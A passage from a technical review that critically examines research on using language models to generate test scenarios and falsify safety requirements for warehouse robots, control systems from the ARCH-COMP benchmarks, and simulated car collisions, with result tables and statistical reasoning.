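Three of the researchers who developed RVSG later set distance limits for the same robot. To label PAL's recordings, Farooq and colleagues took the smallest reading from the front laser scanner in each two-second window. Based on the robot's dimensions, they labelled readings under 0.35 metres unsafe and those from 0.35 to 0.80 metres potentially unsafe. Of the 9,249 samples, 962 were unsafe. If the recordings show routine driving, a general limit of 0.35 metres would fail many ordinary trips, and engineers might want separate limits for shelves and people. For the other two robots in the study, the unsafe limits were 0.5 and 0.6 metres.

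Farooq and colleagues asked VLMs to judge danger from images, using a prompt that described the three safety levels in words, without distances. The models recognised at most 1.06% of the unsafe samples in any configuration. The study therefore gives little support for relying on a VLM's judgment instead of choosing a numerical threshold.

### Scores by requirement

The table gives the averages for each route, with the baseline first and RVSG second. The collision figures come from the runs in which RVSG targeted distance.

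| Route | Average distance (m) | Robot-on-person collisions per run | Jerk | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.020 / 0.666 | 0.2 / 3.7 | 0.980 / 1.371 | 20.433 / 21.024 |
| 2 | 3.717 / 0.809 | 0.1 / 1.9 | 0.613 / 1.354 | 21.585 / 23.024 |
| 3 | 1.950 / 0.390 | 0.7 / 8.0 | 0.949 / 2.239 | 21.695 / 22.066 |
| 4 | 3.433 / 1.432 | 1.2 / 1.3 | 0.890 / 2.698 | 23.958 / 24.606 |
| 5 | 3.226 / 1.501 | 3.5 / 5.3 | 1.636 / 1.221 | 31.189 / 33.217 |

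RVSG's clearest success was in reducing distance, which fell by 53% to 80%. The number of collisions that HuNavSim attributed to the robot also rose on every route. However, eight collisions per run on Route 3 is strangely high for a robot that meets two workers on a trip of roughly twenty seconds. The software may count one prolonged contact several times, in which case the figure shows more contact with people but not eight separate accidents.

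In these results, the robot's average distance from people was often a poor guide to the number of collisions. In the baseline runs, the robot kept a greater average distance on Route 5 than on Route 1 but had more than seventeen times as many collisions. On Route 4, RVSG cut the average distance by more than half, but collisions barely changed. The highest collision count on Route 5, 5.8 per run, came from scenarios that RVSG generated to delay the robot. An engineer who ranked these scenarios by average distance could easily miss the ones with the most collisions.

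Jerk rose on four routes, tripling on Route 4, and fell by a quarter on Route 5. The baseline had its highest jerk and most collisions on Route 5, so workers who followed no particular plan were already disrupting the robot there.

The delays were small, between 1.7% and 6.7%, or two seconds at most. When RVSG targeted efficiency, the robot stood still for an average of 0.15 to 0.35 seconds per run, so the workers slowed or diverted it without blocking it for long. On Route 3, it stood still longer with the baseline, for 1.85 seconds. The short delays may reflect a limit of the generator more than a strength of the robot, because RVSG plans walking routes and a walking worker soon gets out of the way.

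Wu and colleagues also compared the length of the robot's path and the total amount it turned. RVSG had the higher value in 27 of 30 comparisons, and Wu and colleagues describe the other three differences as marginal. Some of the 27 are marginal too. For example, targeting distance on Route 1 lengthened the path by nine millimetres, from 8.482 to 8.491 metres. The effect on turning was often larger, and on Route 4 the robot's total turning rose from 59 to 117 degrees. All these results are reported as averages, and Wu and colleagues used significance tests only for the repeated runs.

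### What separates RVSG from its baseline

The results suggest that RVSG and the baseline differ in more than feedback and memory, the only differences described. On each route, the baseline's secondary figures are identical under all three requirements. On Route 1, for example, it has 0.2 collisions, a path of 8.482 metres and the same three diversity scores, whether the requirement is collision avoidance, stability or efficiency. Wu and colleagues therefore seem to have generated one set of baseline scenarios per route and scored it in three ways. That set can't have been aimed at each requirement in turn, whereas RVSG's prompts always named the requirement being scored.

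RVSG had the right requirement in its prompt, feedback from earlier runs, a choice of five configurations and a memory of past scenarios. The baseline apparently had none of these, and any of them could have contributed to the gain.

Wu and colleagues ran the full version of RVSG with three different targets. Averaged over the five routes, the baseline produced 1.1 collisions per run, while RVSG produced 4.0 when targeting distance, 1.0 when targeting jerk and 1.6 when targeting time. All three versions had the same memory and the same number of simulations, so extra runs alone do not explain the increase in collisions. The choice of target clearly matters, but it affects the prompt, the feedback and which configuration is kept. The prompt and feedback may have led the model to generate closer encounters, or RVSG may mostly have kept the closest ones that came up.

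Wu and colleagues could have separated these effects with two more baselines. The first would name the requirement in the prompt but run each scenario only once. The second would generate five configurations without guidance and keep the worst. If the second had performed as well as RVSG, the feedback would have added nothing.

The paper also does not report how many simulations the baseline received. One of the diversity measures compares the workers' tasks, and every value for both methods matches a whole number divided by 180, to three decimals. Ten scenarios with two workers each contain twenty tasks, which form exactly 180 pairs across different scenarios, so both averages almost certainly cover ten scenarios. Without feedback, the baseline has no revisions to run, so it probably had ten simulations per route, while RVSG had fifty for each requirement.

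### Keeping the worst of five

A generator that runs five configurations and reports the worst has an advantage over one that runs a single configuration, even if it does no learning or planning. Suppose the average distance in a run is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4 metres. A method that runs one configuration scores 2 metres on average. The expected smallest value of n independent uniform draws between 0 and L is L/(n + 1), so a method that runs five configurations and keeps the lowest distance scores 4/6, or about 0.67 metres, on average, which is two thirds lower.

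The share of RVSG's gain that comes from selecting the lowest of five configurations depends on how widely the configurations vary. On Route 1, the distance fell from 3.02 to 0.67 metres. If unguided configurations were spread evenly between 0 and 6.04 metres, matching the baseline average, the lowest of five would average 1.0 metre, and selection would account for about 85% of the drop. If they were spread evenly over only one metre around that average, the lowest of five would average 2.7 metres, and selection would account for 14%. Neither percentage is an estimate of the actual share, because RVSG's configurations are successive revisions of one plan, not independent draws.

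The repeated runs allow a firmer calculation. Wu and colleagues ran selected scenarios thirty times without changing anything, and the scores still varied. If scores follow a bell curve, the most extreme of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations from the mean. A tester who ran one unchanged scenario five times and kept the worst result would therefore gain the amounts in the third column:

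| Score | Standard deviation between repeats | Expected gain from noise alone | RVSG's gain over the baseline, by route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance (m) | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.76 to 0.90 | 1.56 to 2.91 |
| Jerk | 0.90 to 2.30 | 1.05 to 2.67 | −0.42 to 1.81 |
| Time to goal (s) | 0.59 to 1.04 | 0.69 to 1.21 | 0.37 to 2.03 |

On every route, the gain in distance is larger than noise alone would produce. The gain in time is below the lower noise figure on Routes 1, 3 and 4, and the gain in jerk is below the upper noise figure on every route. These comparisons are rough because the standard deviations come from the scenarios that RVSG scored highest and lowest, and results for other scenarios may vary less. Still, RVSG's effect on distance looks real, while much of its effect on jerk and time could come from choosing the worst of five noisy runs.

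The experiment also can't show what the language model contributes, because the baseline uses the same model and random search appeared only in the pilot study. Measuring that contribution would require running a traditional search algorithm with the same fifty simulations.

### Varied descriptions, similar movements

RVSG's scenarios varied more than the baseline's in both their written descriptions and the workers' tasks, for all fifteen combinations of route and requirement. The difference in meaning between descriptions, where 0 is identical, was 0.18–0.25 for RVSG and 0.13–0.15 for the baseline. The number of edits separating the workers' tasks was between 5 and 12 for RVSG and between 4 and 5 for the baseline. Twelve edits is about the length of the phrase "packing area", so even the largest difference may be little more than sending a worker to a different place.

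The recorded movements of the robot and workers were more varied in only seven of the fifteen cases. Four of these were for efficiency, three for stability and none for collision avoidance. On Route 3, the movement score fell from 55.7 to 27.0 when RVSG targeted distance. Thirty runs of a single scenario scored about 22, averaged over the routes, when the repeated scenario was the one in which RVSG had brought people closest to the robot. The ten scenarios on Route 3 were thus only slightly more varied than repeated runs of a single scenario.

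Wu and colleagues suggest that the baseline explores more broadly because it resembles random search. The distance score may also contribute, because it rewards keeping a worker beside the robot, which can be done in a limited number of ways. The results fit this explanation, since movement variety fell most on Routes 1, 2 and 3, where RVSG also reached the lowest distances. This loss of variety weakens RVSG's strongest result, its higher collision counts, because those collisions may come from only one or two faults in the robot's software.

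### Thirty repeats of the highest and lowest scorers

For each route and requirement, Wu and colleagues ran the scenarios with the most and least damaging scores thirty times each. They then compared the two groups across all routes. The reported p-values are consistent with 150 runs per group, thirty from each of the five routes.

When RVSG had targeted distance, the damaging scenarios brought objects closer to the robot in about 76% of comparisons between one run from each group. The difference RVSG found in single runs therefore largely persisted when the scenarios were repeated. The results for collisions were less consistent. The damaging group had more collisions in only 58% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is further evidence that a low average distance is a weak predictor of collisions.

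The scenarios with the most damaging jerk scores produced higher jerk than the least damaging in about 62% of comparisons, and those with the longest times took longer in about 60%. Both differences are statistically significant but fall short of the 63.8% that Wu and colleagues require for a medium effect. Distance and turning differed more clearly between the groups. Among scenarios chosen for time, for example, the damaging ones brought objects closer in 76% of comparisons and made the robot turn more in 80%.

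Pooling the routes makes the time result hard to interpret. If the damaging scenario always took longer than the other on its own route, and times on different routes never overlapped, the pooled figure would still be only 60%. Four out of five comparisons would match runs from different routes, and each group would come out ahead in half of those. The actual times overlap on some routes, so 60% probably also reflects a real weakness, but separate figures for each route would be much more informative.

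Wu and colleagues put more weight on how much the results varied. The damaging scenarios usually had larger standard deviations, which they take as a sign that these scenarios bring out unstable or unexpected behaviour. In the damaging distance scenarios, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5.6 between repeats, compared with 2.7 in the others. But when RVSG targeted efficiency, both distance and jerk varied more in the least damaging scenarios.

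Some of this variation may come from the simulator rather than the robot's decisions. Deliberate noise in the workers' movements is an unlikely cause, because Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues added that option only in HuNavSim 2.0, and Wu and colleagues cite the original version. With version 2.0, a tester can fix the settings that control how people walk to see how much variation remains, then vary them slightly to check whether a failure still occurs.

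RVSG scores each configuration only once, so the one it keeps may just have had an unlucky run. Running every configuration three times would reduce the problem but would raise the number of simulations from 750 to 2,250.

### Differences between routes

The results also depend on the route. When RVSG targeted distance, the damaging scenario brought objects significantly closer than the least damaging one on every route except Route 5. Wu and colleagues suggest that scenarios differ less on Route 5 because it is a straight path, which makes the task simpler. But Route 5 is also the longest route, and the baseline caused the most collisions there. Perhaps all ten scenarios on it were about equally difficult, because two workers anywhere near a long straight path are likely to cross it.

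Among the scenarios chosen for distance, the damaging one produced significantly less jerk than the other on Route 1 but more on Route 4. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the shelves and boxes beside Route 4, which leave the robot less space and force it to adjust more often. In the open area on Route 1, the robot may move smoothly around a worker who stays close. They did not test this explanation, which would require moving the shelves while keeping the workers' paths the same.

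The experiment used one robot and one language model on five routes in a single simulated warehouse. Wu and colleagues plan to try other robots and to have RVSG target several requirements at once. Farooq and colleagues cite RVSG as earlier work, but they study how to detect danger and do not repeat the experiment. Much stronger models than GPT-4.1 are now available, and one might time encounters better or block the robot for longer. But if the distance score stays the same, a stronger model might only get better at keeping a worker beside the robot.

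## LLM-Falsifier: searching for violations of a formal requirement

Control engineers often write a requirement as a formula with numerical limits, which PAL's requirements for its warehouse robot lacked. Falsification is their term for searching for an input that violates the formula. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model for this search.

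They tested LLM-Falsifier on five simulated control systems, not on mobile robots. The systems are a car's automatic transmission, a line of five cars following one another, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16 fighter aircraft, and the controller of a steam condenser. None of them involves pedestrians, camera images or a map. A scenario is a list of numbers, such as throttle and brake settings over time. The advantage of these systems is that every requirement has an exact limit, and results from competing search programs are available for the same requirements.

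### From a formula to a robustness value

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL). Their running example, known as AT1, says that the car's speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds:

always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The objective function for an STL formula is its robustness. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. At a single moment, the margin for AT1 is 120 − speed(t). The rule has to hold throughout the window, so the smallest margin counts, and the margin is smallest when the car is fastest:

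robustness = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of (120 − speed(t)) = 120 − (peak speed in the first 20 seconds)

The car starts at rest, and each run lasts 50 seconds. For each input, LLM-Falsifier sets ten numbers: seven throttle values between 0 and 100 and three brake values between 0 and 325. The throttle values and the brake values are each evenly spaced in time over the run, and the simulator interpolates smoothly between them.

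One input in the paper has full throttle at the first three points, zero throttle after that, and no braking. The third point falls at 16.7 seconds, so the throttle is already closing when the 20-second window ends. The car's speed is about 119.6 by then, which gives a robustness of +0.42. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. The other input keeps full throttle for the whole run. The car reaches about 120.2 at 20 seconds and violates the requirement, with a robustness of −0.21.

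Longer formulas get their robustness from a few rules:

- A condition at one moment has its margin at that moment.
- "Not A" has the robustness of A with the sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values.
- "Always A" has the smallest value of A in the time window.
- "Eventually A" has the largest value of A in the window, because A only has to hold once.

The rules can be nested. One requirement for the line of cars is always[0,70] eventually[0,30] (gap ≥ 15), where the gap is between the last two cars. For each starting moment, the monitor finds the largest gap in the following 30 seconds. The robustness is the smallest of these values minus 15. If the gap reaches only 17 in the worst 30-second stretch, the robustness is 2.

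"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −A and B, where A and B stand for the robustness of each condition. Requirement AT6a says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car reaches 37 in those four seconds, the engine exceeds its limit by 400 and the car exceeds its limit by 2, so the robustness is 400. That number alone doesn't show a search program that the car was already fast enough to violate the requirement and only the engine needed to turn more slowly.

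For a mobile robot, the half-metre safety rule would be written as always (distance ≥ 0.5). Its robustness depends on the closest approach, unlike RVSG's averaged distance score.

### One proposed input per simulation

Before the search, a parser reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the system's files. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues entered the names by hand for the F-16 system, which is written in a different programming language. The language model receives a prompt and returns one input. The simulator runs it, and a monitor calculates the robustness. If the robustness is below zero, the search stops. Otherwise, the input and its result go into the next prompt, which contains the last ten results in the order they occurred.

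LLM-Falsifier starts without random samples, so the language model proposes even the first input. Each proposal is simulated exactly once, and the reported number of simulations includes every failed attempt. RVSG, by contrast, reported the worst of five configurations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also treat each simulator as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same run, so a violation can't result from random variation between runs.

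Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* and called it optimisation by prompting. They gave a language model a list of earlier solutions with their scores and asked for better ones. To fit a straight line to data, they put the 20 best solutions so far in the prompt, sorted by score, and generated up to eight new ones at each step. If the solutions improved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 would often try (8, 4) next. The method worked less well on larger problems. GPT-4 found the shortest route through ten cities in all five test problems, but it never did with 50 cities, where a simple hand-written rule produced slightly shorter routes than GPT-4.

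Those models are now old, but problem size still matters. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) found that language models often recognise the structure of an optimisation problem but make more errors as the number of variables grows. Telling the model what was wrong with its answer helped considerably. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) concludes that the approach suits problems whose structure can be described in words but is weak on continuous numerical ones. Falsification is a continuous numerical problem, but its variables often have meaningful names.

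LLM-Falsifier asks for one candidate at a time, since each needs a slow simulation and asking for eight would be wasteful. Its prompt keeps the latest results rather than the best, so a scenario that nearly violated the requirement on the fifth attempt is no longer in the prompt by the sixteenth. This may hurt a search that needs eighty simulations, though it doesn't affect one that ends after three.

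### Four versions of the prompt

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues wrote four versions of the prompt, each with more information than the one before.

The basic version lists the inputs by number with their ranges, and the history contains only inputs and robustness values. For AT1, the model chooses ten unnamed numbers with no indication that they control a car.

The next version adds the formula and the signal names. Dimension 1 becomes "Throttle level at t=0.0s", and the prompt states that the aim is to violate always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120). The model can now propose full throttle before seeing any results.

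The prompt then gives the output trace for each earlier input, meaning the values of the relevant outputs at the times of the control points. In AT6a, this would show whether the attempt failed because of the engine or the car's speed, which may not be clear from the robustness value.

The full version adds the critical time (the moment that determined the robustness value) and the outputs at that moment. For the near miss on AT1, the prompt gives 20 seconds as the critical time for the robustness value of 0.419, and 119.6 as the speed at that moment. The trace alone doesn't contain this information because it gives the speed at 16.7 and 25 seconds but not at 20.

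The monitor finds the critical time by tracing the robustness value back through the rules that produced it. For "always" it is the moment with the smallest value, for "eventually" the moment with the largest, and for "A and B" it comes from whichever part has the lower value. In the nested formula always[0,10] eventually[1,3] (x ≥ 0), the outer "always" might have its smallest value at second 2. That value depends on x between seconds 3 and 5, so if x is highest at second 3, the critical time is 3. In the paper's example, slightly lowering x at that moment reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54. An input usually can't change an output at one chosen moment, so the critical time is only a rough target.

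### What the extra information contributed

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured the effect of each addition by running all four versions ten times on each of 21 requirements, using OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those runs. The rows are ordered from the hardest requirement to the easiest for the basic prompt. CC stands for the line of cars, and NNx is one of the requirements for the levitating magnet.

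| Requirement | Scores only | With formula and names | With output traces | With critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 | 0 | 3; 32.0 | 3; 50.0 | 0 |
| AT6b | 5; 60.2 | 9; 50.7 | 10; 14.2 | 10; 9.3 |
| AT6a | 7; 42.6 | 9; 33.9 | 10; 15.3 | 10; 9.7 |
| AT1 | 9; 25.2 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.4 | 10; 1.2 |
| CC3 | 10; 14.7 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |
| CC5 | 10; 12.0 | 5; 59.0 | 4; 49.5 | 7; 29.0 |
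| F16 | 10; 3.3 | 10; 4.1 | 10; 1.9 | 10; 3.2 |
| NNx | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 |

The formula and names made the biggest difference on AT1 and CC3. On AT6a and AT6b, the output traces mattered more. There the car has to gain speed while the engine stays under 3,000 rpm, and the traces show which of these two conditions was not met.

The extra information mostly made successful searches shorter. Across all 21 requirements, the basic prompt succeeded in 128 of 210 runs and the full prompt in 138. The averages understate the difference on the harder requirements because they leave out failed runs. On AT6b, five of the ten runs with the basic prompt failed after 100 simulations. Counting those runs as 100 simulations each raises the average from 60.2 to 80.1.

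On CC5, which nests several conditions on the gaps between cars, the model did best without the extra information, when it had only the scores. Perhaps the formula led it to keep trying a plausible but wrong way to violate the requirement. On NNx, the extra information made no difference, because the model found a violation on its first attempt in every run, even without names or a formula.

The second version adds both the formula and the names, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing what to violate from the effect of knowing what the inputs do. Testing a prompt with the formula but neutral labels such as "input 1" and "output 1" would show how much of the improvement on AT1 comes from words like "throttle".

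### Results against the competition's tools

The 21 requirements come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. Research groups have used it to compare falsification tools since 2017. Under the rules described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each team runs its own tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and reports how many runs succeeded and the average number of simulations in those runs.

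The strongest tool on these requirements was FReaK, which fits a surrogate model, a set of linear equations, to completed simulations. A solver calculates which input would give the lowest robustness if those equations were accurate, and FReaK tries that input in the real simulator. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains that if the predicted violation doesn't occur, FReaK retrains the surrogate with the new data and tries again.

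Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier outside the competition, using GPT-5-mini with high reasoning effort and the full prompt, then placed their results in the 2025 ranking. The ranking put higher success rates first and used the average number of simulations to break ties. To save money, they stopped each run after 100 simulations.

LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, its first simulation found a violation in all ten runs. The table shows a selection in the same format as before.

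| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best competition tool | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed at most 120 for 20 s | 10; 1.0 | 10; 4.8 | 0 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10; 4.7 | 10; 6.2 | 10; 251.3 |
| CC1: last two cars at most 40 apart | 10; 1.0 | 10; 3.6 | 10; 10.4 |
| CC5: nested rule on gaps between cars | 10; 17.1 | 10; 31.4 | 10; 28.5 |
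| CCx: all neighbouring cars more than 7.5 apart | 10; 9.0 | 10; 110.5 | 7; 338.1 |
| F16: aircraft stays above the ground | 10; 1.0 | 10; 1.0 | not run |
| AT53: no shift out of third gear within 2.5 s | 10; 2.3 | 10; 1.1 | 10; 18.6 |
| CC4: gap of at least 8 for 5 s at regular intervals | 5; 58.6 | 10; 176.7 | 0 |
| NN: magnet settles near its target | 1; 97.0 | 10; 2.0 | 10; 38.6 |
| NNβ: the same with a wider tolerance | 0 | 10; 30.9 | not run |
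| AT51: no shift out of first gear within 2.5 s | 0 | 10; 8.7 | 1; 923.0 |
| AT54: no shift out of fourth gear within 2.5 s | 0 | 10; 2.4 | 3; 932.0 |
| SC: condenser pressure stays within limits | 0 | 10; 45.1 | not run |

FReaK was the best competition tool in every row except CC5, where ARIsTEO, another surrogate-based tool, was best. Random sampling needed fewer simulations than ARIsTEO on CC5, so none of the specialised tools was worth using for that requirement.

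Many of LLM-Falsifier's first places were on easy requirements. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left out any benchmark that random search could break within 75 simulations more than half the time. In the 2025 competition, random sampling typically needed fewer than 75 simulations on ten of these 21 requirements, and LLM-Falsifier came first on eight of those ten. Its other six first places were on AT1, AT6b, AT6c, NNx, CCx and F16. The results on AT6b and CCx are probably the most convincing, because LLM-Falsifier needed far fewer simulations than random sampling on both and rarely broke either on the first attempt, so it had to use feedback.

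The competition also let each team choose whether to describe its inputs as a smooth curve or a series of steps, and how many control points to use, which can change how hard a requirement is to break. The fairest comparison is with Ψ-TaLiRo, because LLM-Falsifier is built on it and uses the same input format. LLM-Falsifier did better than Ψ-TaLiRo's competition entry on 16 requirements and worse on two (AT54 and NN), and neither broke the other three. However, the entry had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a system, and it sampled 100 inputs before it began to use the results. Where it needed fewer than 100 simulations on average, it was mostly finding violations through this initial sampling.

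According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a tool in the 2019 competition also needed only one simulation to find a violation on some benchmarks, though only after training. LLM-Falsifier needs no training on the system under test.

### The requirements it failed to break

FReaK found violations of all 21 requirements in all ten runs. LLM-Falsifier did so for 15 of the requirements. It never found a violation of AT51, AT54, NNβ or SC, and it found one for NN in only one run, on the 97th simulation, although uniform random sampling succeeded on NN in all ten runs.

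Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that their cap of 100 simulations may make LLM-Falsifier's success rate look lower than it would be with 1,500. The cap could well explain the failure on CC4, where FReaK needed 177 simulations on average. It doesn't explain the other failures well, since FReaK found a violation of each of those five requirements in fewer than 50 simulations on average, and random sampling needed about 39 on NN.

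The robustness score is part of the problem for AT51 and AT54. Because a gear is a whole number, the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the input changes, and the model gets no signal of whether it is getting closer to a violation. The requirements for second and third gear have the same weakness, but random sampling finds violations of both within 20 simulations on average, so a search can succeed without guidance from the score.

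The input format also affects the results. LLM-Falsifier's throttle values are more than eight seconds apart and joined by a smooth curve, which makes sudden changes difficult. In the competition's other category, where inputs change in steps, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in every run after about 20 simulations. With smooth inputs, Ψ-TaLiRo never found one either.

The signal names are little help on the magnet and the condenser. The magnet's only input is its target position, and knowing the words "reference" and "position" wouldn't tell a person which sequence of targets makes this particular neural network overshoot. The condenser's input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and FReaK was the only tool in the 2025 competition that violated the condenser's requirement using inputs of unrestricted shape.

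Another language-model tool did better on some of these requirements. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe theirs as the first language-model falsifier guided by robustness, to their knowledge, but GLLMPro had already taken part in that year's competition. As Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe it, GLLMPro asks GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time and discards duplicates and invalid ones before simulation. It used the stepped inputs and up to 1,500 simulations per run:

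| Requirement | GLLMPro | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10; 1.0 | 0 |
| AT51 | 10; 36.4 | 10; 20.5 |
| AT54 | 10; 161.0 | 10; 47.9 |
| NN | 10; 158.2 | 10; 277.2 |
| CC5 | 7; 250.9 | 10; 37.4 |

It also found a violation of NNβ in every run, after 170 simulations on average. So a language model can find inputs that violate AT51, AT54, NN and NNβ if it has enough simulations and a different input format. But on AT51, AT54 and CC5, drawing inputs at random would have been quicker. Both tools violate AT1 immediately and have trouble with gear changes, which suggests that the pattern depends more on the requirements than on the details of either program.

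### Physical knowledge, extreme values or memory

The simplest explanation for the successes is that the model uses the meanings of the names. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues couldn't see the GPT-5 models' full reasoning, so they examined the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that also found a violation of AT1 quickly. Its reasoning before the first simulation included "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." Its reasoning on AT6a correctly identified that, for a violation, the engine had to stay below 3,000 rpm while the car exceeded 35 within four seconds. A numerical search program has to find such relationships by running simulations.

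This gives the language model a large advantage over random sampling on AT1. The near miss shows that even the fourth throttle value, at 25 seconds, affects the result. If a violation needs the first four throttle values to be above 95, a random input would meet that condition once in 160,000 draws (0.05⁴), even with no limit on the brake. The ten random-sampling runs covered 15,000 inputs in total and found no violation.

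But the winning input on AT1 is also simple, with every value at one end of its range. A program with no built-in knowledge of cars could try every combination of constant minimum or maximum throttle and brake in at most four simulations. The ATheNA team, which wrote its own search hints for the competition, aimed for similar extremes on CC1 (high throttle, low brake) and CC2 (low throttle, high brake).

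The F-16 results also suggest that some of LLM-Falsifier's advantage may come from trying extreme values early. The input consists of three starting angles, so there are eight combinations of extreme values. ATheNA's hint is to start with as much roll and as little pitch as possible, which two of the eight combinations do. If both cause a crash, trying the eight in random order would find one after three simulations on average. GPT-5-nano needed 3.3 with the basic prompt and 3.2 with the full one. A baseline that also tried extreme values early would show how much of the advantage comes from doing so.

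Names can't explain the result on NNx, since GPT-5-nano violated the requirement immediately without them. Ψ-TaLiRo found no violation on NNx in any of its ten runs, with what should be the same input format. Either an obvious default, such as the middle or end of each range, violates the requirement, or the two set-ups differ. LLM-Falsifier's results table lists random sampling as having failed on NNx, NNβ, F16 and SC, but according to the 2025 competition report by Khandait and colleagues, nobody ran random sampling on these four. The other random-sampling figures match the report exactly, so the zeros for these four are probably blank cells that were read as failures.

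AT6a, AT6b and AT6c provide better evidence of reasoning, because extreme values don't violate them. ATheNA's hint for all three is a throttle of about 45%. LLM-Falsifier found violations within three to five simulations on average, while random sampling needed between 74 and 251.

The benchmarks may also have been in the model's training data. The formulas have been public for years, and the competition reports print ATheNA's hints in plain English for every requirement. The hint for AT1 is essentially to keep the throttle high and the brake low, the same strategy the language models proposed. The ablation doesn't rule out memorization, because a name like "throttle" next to the AT1 formula could prompt recall as easily as reasoning.

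There is weak evidence against simple recall. ATheNA's hint for AT51 gives throttle values of 35%, 0% and 50% with heavy braking, yet LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of that requirement. The evidence is weak because the hint was written for a different input format and ATheNA succeeded in only four of ten runs. On AT1, anyone who has driven a car could find the answer without having seen the benchmark. Recall is a more serious concern for the F-16 and the line of cars, where the right input is less obvious.

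Testing with renamed signals and changed limits would help settle the question, as would testing on systems built after the model was trained. In 2025, the competition introduced five synthetic systems with meaningless signal names, but only for stepped inputs, a category that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues left out.

### Time, cost and the need for good names

A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the transmission, each round of LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds on average with GPT-5-mini, 11 with GPT-5-nano and 4 with gpt-oss-20b. At 82 seconds per round, finding a violation of AT6b takes about six and a half minutes. Random sampling needs 247 more simulations, so LLM-Falsifier is faster if a simulation takes longer than about 1.6 seconds. Compared with FReaK, it saves only 1.5 simulations, so, ignoring FReaK's own computing time, LLM-Falsifier is faster only if a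 simulation takes more than four minutes.

The whole evaluation cost around $100 in model fees. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say this is much more than traditional methods cost, and they recommend their approach mainly for systems that are slow to simulate. Detailed robot simulators are often slow, but nobody has yet tested LLM-Falsifier on one.

A stronger model helped on the harder requirements. With the same full prompt, GPT-5-mini broke CCx in all ten runs, GPT-5-nano in one and gpt-oss-20b in none. GPT-5-mini also had a higher reasoning setting, which may explain some or all of the difference. Although GPT-5-mini was the strongest model, gpt-oss-20b did better on CC5 and AT54. On CC5, it needed 9 simulations and GPT-5-mini needed 17. It was also the only one of the three that ever broke AT54, once in ten runs.

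Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues expect their method to work best when the names of the signals suggest how inputs affect outputs. They propose combining it with a numerical search, so that the language model chooses a promising region and the search makes the fine adjustments. Guo and Bereyhi reach a similar conclusion about optimisation in general and recommend that conventional algorithms check and enforce the numerical details. For NN, even switching to random sampling after ten failed attempts would probably have turned nine failures into successes.

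## Teach-to-Crash: two language models searching for car collisions

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the search between two language models, whereas LLM-Falsifier used one. A small model, the Student, writes scenarios in which two adversarial cars drive close to the car under test on a multi-lane road. The requirement is that the car under test must not collide with either of them. A stronger model, the Teacher, advises the Student when the search stops making progress.

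About nine in ten of the scenarios ended in a collision, a higher share than for two earlier generators. It is less clear what the Teacher contributed, or how many of the collisions indicate a fault in the tested car.

### Two cars on a nine-cell grid

The scenarios run in CARLA on the Town06 map, which has long stretches of road with four to six lanes. A run lasts 60 seconds unless a collision ends it early. The tested car's target speed is 60 mph in Setup A and about 48 mph in Setup B. Its driver is CARLA's *Traffic Manager*, a program meant mainly to fill the simulated roads with traffic. It reads every vehicle's position and speed directly from the simulator, so these tests can't expose errors in interpreting camera images. It brakes when its planned path overlaps with another vehicle's.

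A three-by-three grid moves with the tested car, which occupies the middle cell. Cell 1 is front left, cell 2 is straight ahead and cell 8 is directly to the left, so the numbers apparently run clockwise. A scenario gives each adversarial car six pairs of numbers, one for every ten seconds. Each pair contains a target speed from 0 to 60 mph and a target cell. Ghazal and colleagues give the opening of one scenario, in which the first car has the pairs [32, 1] and [32, 2] and the second has [28, 5] and [28, 4]. The table shows what these pairs mean and adds invented values for the remaining 40 seconds.

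| Time | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 s | 32 mph, front left (1) | 28 mph, rear right (5) |
| 10–20 s | 32 mph, ahead (2) | 28 mph, right (4) |
| 20–30 s | 20 mph, ahead (2) | 28 mph, right (4) |
| 30–40 s | 10 mph, ahead (2) | 20 mph, right (4) |
| 40–50 s | 30 mph, front left (1) | 40 mph, front right (3) |
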